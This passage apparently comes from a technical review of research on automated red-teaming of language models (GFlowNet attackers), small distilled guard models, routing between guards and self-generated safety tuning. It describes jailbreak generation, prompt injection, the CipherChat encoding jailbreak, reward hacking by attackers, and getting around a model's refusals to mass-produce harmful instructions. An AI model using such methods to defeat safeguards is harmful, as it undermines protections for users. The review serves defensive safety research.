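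Their other experiments help explain the gain. The new fluency rule raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67, the pairwise loss raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121, so about half of the improvement came from the fluency rule. The pairwise loss did only about as well as replacing Z with an average (106) or median (110) from each batch. Removing the learned Z seems to matter more than the method used to remove it. Similarly, in red-teaming tests by Liu and colleagues, an earlier method with a learned Z failed to converge, while their version without one remained stable.

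The cross-attack test of Stable-GFlowNet resembled the one in *Active Attacks*. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded 22.53% of the time against a target tuned on the original GFlowNet's prompts, while the original's attacks succeeded 0.03% of the time against a target tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts. The two papers changed GFlowNet in different ways and used different baselines, but both found that roughly a quarter of the new attacks survived safety tuning on GFlowNet prompts, which makes it hard to attribute the result to a missing smoothing stage.

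Tuning on the original GFlowNet prompts still protected the target better than tuning on prompts from the other older methods Kwon and colleagues used. Stable-GFlowNet's attacks succeeded 56.25% of the time against a target tuned on prompts from Jailbreak-R1, a much larger attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The rate was 83.24% when the prompts came from Rainbow Teaming, which has a language model rewrite stored prompts to cover a fixed grid of topics and styles.

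Tuning on GFlowNet prompts also appears to have cut the success rate of Rainbow Teaming's attacks from 66.11% to 0.33%, but the starting figure is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Kwon and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming's success rate as low and count 38 successful prompts out of 1,024, which is under 4%. The real drop may have been only a few percentage points.

These defences can't be credited to the generated prompts alone, because every tuning set also contained the two public collections of harmful prompts that Kwon and colleagues had used to prepare the attacker. The researchers did not test a model tuned only on those collections. They probably can't explain the whole effect, because 64.13% of GFlowNet attacks still succeeded against the target tuned on the collections plus Rainbow Teaming's prompts.

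Both groups checked whether safety tuning had damaged the target's general abilities. Yun and colleagues found similar scores on six standard benchmarks before and after tuning, and Kwon and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.3 points at most. These results rule out a model that refuses everything, but they are much weaker evidence that the model still answers a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking about poisons, the users whom excessive refusals would affect most.

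### Tests on frontier models

Nobody appears to have published a test of Lee's method on the leading models of 2026. Most of the target models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and each attack is a single message.

OpenAI has used a related idea on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacker against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time, then using its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The paper focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take control of an AI agent. As in *Active Attacks*, the attacker has to keep finding new weaknesses because the old ones stop working. But this attacker is trained by reinforcement learning and can query a defender repeatedly and revise its attack before submitting it, so its success is little evidence of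 whether GFlowNet sampling would work at that scale.

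## Guard models and self-generated safety data

Lee's red-teaming method needs a guard model to score five responses to every new prompt, and companies that run chatbots may also use guard models as filters. In 2024, the leading open guard models had 7 billion parameters or more, which made them slow for red-teaming and too big for a phone. In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) tried to build a much smaller guard model that was about as accurate. Haebin Seong, of the security company Theori, is an equal first author, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2025.

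### Distilling a large guard model into a small one

They used knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the judgements of a large "teacher". The teacher was Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and the student was DeBERTa-v3-large, with 435 million. For each prompt and response, let p be the teacher's probability that the pair is harmful, q the student's probability, and c the dataset's own label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). Training minimizes

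(1 − λ) · KL(p ‖ q) + λ · BCE(c, q)

The first term measures how far the student's prediction is from the teacher's. The second, binary cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the correct label, so it grows quickly when the student is confidently wrong. Lee and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which weights the terms equally, and got the best results by rounding the teacher's probabilities to 0 or 1.

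The labelled examples came from WildGuardMix, a public dataset also used to train *WildGuard* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter guard model. The harmful prompts in such datasets lack variety, so a student trained only on them tends to miss new kinds of harmful request. Lee and colleagues therefore had a language model write additional harmful prompts.

Lee and colleagues generated harmful instructions with Gemma-1.1-2b-it, a small safety-trained model that usually refuses to write them. Getting around its refusals raised the success rate from 13% to 97%, and they collected 100,000 instructions. A second model wrote a refusal to each instruction, and a third, which had lost its safety training, wrote a harmful answer. The dataset also included each instruction without a response, so that the student model would learn to judge prompts on their own. Llama Guard 3 then labelled all three versions.

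Because the teacher labels the synthetic examples, the two terms of the loss are identical for them, and the student learns to copy the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. The WildGuardMix examples have labels from the dataset, which can correct the teacher's mistakes.

### Accuracy on four benchmarks

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. The F1 score combines them:

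F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A guard model flags a text when the harmfulness score it gives the text is above a threshold. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers all thresholds, so it measures how well the guard ranks harmful texts above harmless ones.

Two of the benchmarks, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, contain only prompts. The other two, HarmBench and the test portion of WildGuardMix, pair prompts with responses. These are the averages over all four:

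| Guard model | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (the teacher) | 8 billion | 0.7080 | 0.7720 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.7479 | not available |
| Student, no added data | 435 million | 0.7274 | 0.7962 |
| Student, randomly edited examples added | 435 million | 0.7133 | 0.8161 |
| Student, GFlowNet prompts added | 435 million | 0.7276 | 0.8050 |
| Student, HarmAug data added | 435 million | 0.7357 | 0.8362 |

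The student beats its teacher even without the added data, probably because it also learned from WildGuardMix's labels. That training helps it on the WildGuardMix test, which comes from the same collection. The rest of its lead comes from ToxicChat, where the teacher does badly. On the other three benchmarks, the student nearly matches the teacher, which is a good result given that the teacher is 18 times its size. The teacher's average F1 there is 0.782 to the student's 0.771, and its average AUPRC is 0.867 to 0.863.

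HarmAug's own contribution is clearest in AUPRC, which rose by 0.040. The F1 gain of 0.008 is about as large as the variation between training runs.

### Why the GFlowNet prompts helped so little

Adding 100,000 prompts from a GFlowNet attacker barely changed the student model's scores. Even randomly swapping, inserting and deleting words in the existing examples raised AUPRC more, though it lowered F1.

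The experiment didn't use Lee's earlier method in full, so the poor result may not apply to the full method. The attacker had no target model. Its reward combined fluency with Llama Guard 3's score for the prompt alone, so it learned to write prompts that sound harmful, whether or not any model would answer them. Lee and colleagues also don't describe a smoothing stage for this attacker.

The full method might not have helped much either. Its reward raises the guard's score to the tenth power, which favours cases the teacher is already sure about, while a classifier probably learns more from borderline ones. HarmAug's paired responses may also matter because they show the student a safe and a harmful answer to the same instruction. The paper doesn't specify whether the GFlowNet prompts came with responses. The result suggests that prompts that only sound harmful add little to a guard that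 already has a large labelled dataset. It provides almost no evidence about safety tuning, which uses prompts that drew harmful answers from a target model.

HarmAug's advantage also depends on which model writes the instructions. Of the six models Lee and colleagues tried, only Gemma, the smallest, did clearly better than random edits, which gave an AUPRC of 0.816. The other five gave between 0.812 and 0.822. It is unclear why Gemma did better.

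### Cost, red-teaming and new jailbreaks

Processing the WildGuardMix test set cost 2.2 cents with the student and 8.3 cents with the teacher, and peak memory was 3.4 GB for the student and 28.8 GB for the teacher. Lee and colleagues took these measurements on a data-centre GPU. The student would still take up a large share of the memory on a phone with 6 to 12 GB.

They also used the student as the guard model in Lee's red-teaming method, this time with a target model and the smoothing stage. Training took about 9 hours, compared with more than 17 with Llama Guard 3. When Llama Guard 3 judged the attackers, the one trained with the student scored 0.82 and the one trained with Llama Guard 3 scored 0.99. The student's attacker wrote more varied prompts, with an average distance between prompts of 0.74, compared with 0.65. Attackers trained with two older, small classifiers scored 0.00, a clear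 case of reward hacking.

A deployed guard also needs updates as new jailbreaks appear. Both the student and the teacher initially failed to detect CipherChat, a jailbreak that encodes harmful text. Lee and colleagues trained both on 25 encoded examples mixed with WildGuardMix data. The student's AUPRC on CipherChat rose from below 0.5 to above 0.9 in half the teacher's training time, while the teacher still detected it poorly. But Lee and colleagues describe no separate test set, so the student may have memorized the 25 examples.

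### Outside tests and newer guard models

Other groups have adopted the student model, now called HarmAug-Guard. Mozilla.ai supports it in a software library, documented on the page *HarmAug-Guard*. The most useful outside test is in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which compared four guard models and chose HarmAug-Guard to train an attacker.

In that comparison, HarmAug-Guard caught 84.7% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 81.4% of those in ToxicChat, compared with 74.5% and 48.9% for Llama Guard 3. It also raised more false alarms, flagging 27% of the harmless prompts in another benchmark, JailbreakBench, compared with 23% for Llama Guard 3 and 14% for Llama Guard 4. High recall is useful in a filter, but in red-teaming the extra false alarms reward the attacker for harmless prompts.

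Newer work supports the idea that a small guard can perform as well as a larger one. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a 395-million-parameter classifier that averaged an F1 of 82.90 on a 100-point scale, compared with 82.50 for a 3-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Na calls small classifiers "the road not taken", but HarmAug had already trained one in 2024. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a 0.8-billion-parameter guard averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven prompt benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for WildGuard. WildGuard had a slightly higher F1 than HarmAug's student in 2024, so the student is probably no longer among the best small guards.

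### Choosing between a small and a large guard

A small guard still makes some mistakes that a large one would avoid. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to send only those cases to the large guard. Dong Bok Lee is an equal first author. The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL, a language-processing conference.

Their main experiment paired the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, which had F1 scores of 0.670 and 0.705 on WildGuardMix. A perfect chooser would use the large guard only when it was right and the small one was wrong. It would reach an F1 score of 0.810 while sending only 5% of cases to the large guard. This beats the large guard alone because the small one is sometimes right when the large one is wrong. But choosing perfectly requires the correct answers, so 0.810 is an upper limit.

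SafeRoute trains a small network, called a router, to predict which cases need the large guard. Few training examples do, so the researchers had a language model paraphrase each example seven times. The router takes as input the small guard's internal representation of the text, which the small guard computes anyway, so routing adds little computation. If the router's score exceeds a threshold, the large guard classifies the text.

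A simpler rule is to call the large guard whenever the small guard's prediction is uncertain, but this doesn't account for whether the large guard would do better. The router averaged an F1 of 0.50 over six benchmarks at identifying the cases that needed the large guard, compared with 0.35 for the simpler rule. The simpler rule did better on OpenAI Moderation.

Lee and colleagues also prove that the system's average loss exceeds the perfect chooser's by at most M · √P, where P is the probability of a routing error and M reflects how much the two guards' losses differ. In practice, the system roughly matched the large guard's accuracy with less delay, but fell well short of the perfect chooser. It suits servers better than phones because the large guard still has to be available.

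### Safety data from the model itself

Guard models can also select training data. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, can become less safe as developers train them to solve harder problems. Developers can address this by fine-tuning them on safe answers from a larger model, but this can weaken their reasoning. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) instead had each model write its own safe answers. Lee, who worked on the paper as an intern at the game company KRAFTON, and Sangwoo Park are equal first authors.

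The method assumes that a model can recognize a harmful request even if it usually complies. The researchers add an instruction to each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model then writes its reasoning and a response. It answers harmless prompts as usual. Llama Guard 3 filters out any responses it classifies as unsafe. The researchers then remove the added instruction from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining responses, so that it learns to refuse harmful requests without being told to.

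The mathematical argument for using the model's own answers is short. Let p be the model's original distribution over responses to a prompt, α the probability that a response passes the filter, and p⁺ the distribution of the responses that pass. For any distribution r of training responses that all pass,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the same for every r, and the second is zero only when r equals p⁺. The model's own accepted answers are therefore the closest safe training data to its original behaviour. This holds exactly for harmless prompts. For harmful ones, the added instruction changes the answers, so they keep their advantage over a larger teacher's only if that change is small enough. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that closeness alone doesn't determine how well the tuned model reasons.

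With ThinkSafe, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses to HarmBench prompts fell from 38.21% to 9.63%, while its average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 74.47% to 77.18%. The researchers also measured refusals of harmless prompts, which Lee's red-teaming paper had not done, and these rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. Their overall safety score averages this refusal rate with the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks, so lower is better. ThinkSafe had the best score on six of the seven models. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1, which uses a larger teacher model, scored 13.59 to ThinkSafe's 19.09 but produced a model that reasoned less accurately. Small models still often responded harmfully, and Qwen3-0.6B did so for 40% of HarmBench prompts.

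ThinkSafe was also faster than a reinforcement-learning method that rewarded safe responses. On Qwen3-0.6B, it took about 3 hours, including data generation, compared with 21.3 hours for the other method. ThinkSafe had a better safety score (29.65 compared with 37.0, where lower is better) but slightly lower reasoning accuracy.

The added instruction seems to matter a lot. In a comparison without it, the researchers kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe, and Qwen3-8B's safety score worsened from 19.6 to 21.3. ThinkSafe improved the score to 4.5. The strict rule probably exaggerates the difference, because it mostly keeps prompts that the model already handles safely.

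The biggest weakness in this evidence is that Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged the responses on the three harmfulness benchmarks. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3's recall on harmful responses is only 53.56% across five benchmarks. A kind of harm it misses could therefore enter the training data and then count as safe in the tests. Using the same model for both steps may also favour ThinkSafe over methods such as STAR-1, which selected its data with a different judge. The training prompts came from an existing dataset instead of Lee's attacker, and the researchers did not train a new attacker against the tuned models.
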